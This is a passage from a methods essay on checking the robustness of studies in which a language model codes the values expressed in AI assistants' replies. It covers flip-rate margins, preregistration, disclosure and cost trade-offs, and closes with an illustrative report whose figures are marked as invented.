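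Another option is to code each reply with the main prompt and eight combinations drawn at random for that reply from the other 143. This also takes 4,500 codes, and a regression like the one Nakamura and colleagues used can estimate each element's average effect across many versions of the rest of the prompt. But the study can't report a complete result for any alternative prompt, because none is used on all 500 replies.

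The nine prompts leave out three of the checks that use a model: a repeat of the main prompt, a version with neutral labels and a run with a second model. These checks add 1,500 codes, for a total of 6,000.

If 50 of the 500 codes change, the flip rate $f$ is 10%, and its 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{f(1-f)}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{500}} \approx 0.026$$

The flip rate in the larger collection is therefore probably between 7.4% and 12.6%. The margin of error is much wider for a single value such as Tradition. If the model codes only 50 replies as Tradition under the main prompt and five of those codes change, the flip rate is again 10%, but the margin is about 8 percentage points.

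A researcher comparing two flip rates should account for both coming from the same replies. Suppose that, out of 500 replies, 50 change code under the rival definition and 30 under a paraphrase, with 15 changing under both. Then 35 change only under the definition and 15 only under the paraphrase. The difference is 4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 2.7 points, so the definition probably has a larger effect than the rewording.

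These margins are valid only if the replies are independent. If several come from the same conversation, the researcher can estimate the margin by resampling whole conversations, as Camuffo and colleagues recommend for grouped data. The margins also cover only the choice of replies, not the choice of paraphrases, and testing two paraphrases provides little information about how many codes a third would change.

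### Preregistration and disclosure

In preregistration, researchers publish a dated plan before they see the results. Camuffo and colleagues compare trying prompts until one gives the desired result to p-hacking, or repeating an analysis until the result is statistically significant. They ask researchers to register how they will combine codes and what level of agreement will trigger human review. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) provides a template for such a plan.

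A plan for a value study should also name the main prompt, the alternatives, the cut-off and the comparison of interest. It should define what would count as a changed conclusion, such as a reversed ranking or a difference that is no longer significant. It can also state which replies should be coded differently under the rival definition, and in which direction.

Researchers still need to try out a prompt before they register it. They can revise it freely on separate development texts, like those of Fang and colleagues, then freeze and register it. In Fang and colleagues' example, a model rated how specific students' learning goals were. It scored seven of ten conversations one point too high, apparently because it also gave credit for goals being measurable and actionable. Revising the prompt eventually raised alpha from 0.22 to 0.89.

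Other researchers also need to know exactly which model a study used and what input the model received. *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence* (2025) proposes standards for political and social science that include reporting the exact model, the dates and mode of access, the settings and the prompts, ideally in the main text. The GUIDE-LLM checklist for behavioural science covers similar details. Its list of uses, as given in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), includes evaluating a model's output. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), which completed the checklist, gives a snapshot date and months of access for a version of GPT-4o with "latest" in its name. The name alone might not identify the version, because a developer can later use it for a newer model.

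A value-coding study should publish its full prompt, including the codebook, the worked examples, every label order and the instructions for the answer. It should also publish the program that turned answers into codes and report how many answers were invalid. Fang and colleagues recommend logging every request and answer, and removing personal information before publishing the log.

Others can't rerun a model that its developer has retired, even if the study discloses everything about how it was used. Cheng and colleagues therefore test an open-weight backup, a model that researchers can download and keep. In every task where a closed model did best, at least one open model showed no statistically detectable difference in accuracy. This doesn't show that the two are equally accurate. If two models code 200 texts and exactly one of them is right on 20% of those texts, a difference in accuracy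 of up to about 6 percentage points could go undetected. Two equally accurate models can also make different mistakes, so the researcher should check that the backup leads to the same conclusion. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) requires authors to state whether they tested their results across models or over time.

The study should report the result from every registered configuration, including results that disagree with the main one. An average or a range doesn't show which change caused the disagreement. Drafts discarded during development can stay in the log.

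The study should also report results separately for each value and each group it compares. An overall flip rate of 10% could mean that 4% of X's codes changed and 16% of Y's, which is much more worrying for a comparison than 10% for both. Törnberg asks for subsets such as languages to be validated separately, and Fang and colleagues recommend planning the expert labels around the groups a study will compare.

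### Objections to the checks

These checks take time and money. With 500 texts, following Camuffo and colleagues' full recommendation would require 60,000 to 100,000 codes, mostly for repeat runs. If one repeat of the main prompt changes only 2% of the codes, the researcher would learn more by spending the rest of the budget on other prompts. Fang and colleagues point out that some providers charge less for jobs that can wait, or for prompts that begin with the same text. Putting the codebook before the reply can therefore reduce the cost.

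Expert labels are probably the larger expense. In a small study, experts who have to code 200 of 500 texts to check the model could code the other 300 too, which would make the model unnecessary. Fang and colleagues accept that manual coding can be cheaper for small projects. The 500-text design makes most sense when the texts represent a collection too large for experts to code. A researcher who can't afford all ten checks could start with expert labels, a repeat run, one paraphrase and one rival definition.

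Another objection is that the choice of alternatives is arbitrary. Camuffo and colleagues asked GPT-4o which of two business models was more likely to succeed, which was the better idea and which was better written. The first two questions produced nearly the same answers, while the third shifted them by 12 to 13 points. Including the third question would make an otherwise robust result look fragile, but it isn't a fair test of robustness because writing quality is a different concept from success.

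Researchers can reduce this freedom by taking alternative definitions from published codebooks, explaining why each fits the research question, and preregistering them. Some arbitrariness will remain, so researchers can claim only that their result held under the alternatives they tested.

The lack of an agreed pass mark makes reviewing harder, but a single pass mark for all studies would be misleading. A flip rate of 10% may be harmless if one assistant leads another by 20 points, but it could overturn a 3-point lead if most of the flips affect one assistant. Fang and colleagues advise setting a target for each study, which suits these differences better than a fixed kappa. For a comparison, the researcher can work out how unequal the coder's errors would have to be between assistants to reverse the result, then check whether the expert labels rule out a gap that large.

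Combining several prompts can make results worse. Camuffo and colleagues take a majority vote across runs, then prompts, then models, which keeps any error that most of them share. When Cheng and colleagues added votes from the second- and third-best models, agreement with experts rose for detecting breakdowns in conversations but fell for classifying speakers' intentions.

A study should average results only across different wordings of the same question. An average over prompts about "care for someone close" and "freely given care for someone close" measures neither concept. The researcher can exclude a poor prompt from the average under a rule fixed in advance, such as a maximum share of invalid answers, but should still report that prompt's result.

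### An example of a report

Here is how the study of X and Y might report its checks, with invented numbers:

> We developed the prompt on 100 other replies, then registered it with eight alternatives on 2 March 2026. Model M (version of 14 January 2026, temperature 0) coded 250 replies from each assistant through the developer's API on 9–12 March. Under the main prompt, 34% of X's replies and 22% of Y's appealed to Benevolence, a difference of 12 points (95% interval 4 to 20). Running the same prompt again changed 2% of the codes. Two paraphrases changed 4% and 5%, two other label orders 4% and 6%, a 0–10 scale 8%, removing the examples 7%, turning on reasoning 6%, and neutral labels 5%. X led by 9 to 13 points in all these runs, and by 10 points with a second model. When we changed the definition to require that care be freely given, 14% of the codes changed (22% for X and 6% for Y), and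 Y led by 4 points (interval −2 to 10). Two experts coded a random 100 replies from each assistant under the main definition (kappa 0.64) and resolved their disagreements. The model found 27 of the 31 Benevolence replies from X and 19 of the 22 from Y. It wrongly added the code to 4 of X's other 69 replies and 5 of Y's other 78. After we corrected for these errors, X led by 14 points (interval 4 to 24). We conclude that X appeals to the welfare of close people more often than Y, but not that it more often presents such care as freely given. Our archive contains all prompts, logs and results for the other nine values.

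The experts in this example used only the main definition, so Y's small lead under the rival definition could still come from coding errors or chance. To check that lead, they would have to code the same 200 replies again under the rival definition.
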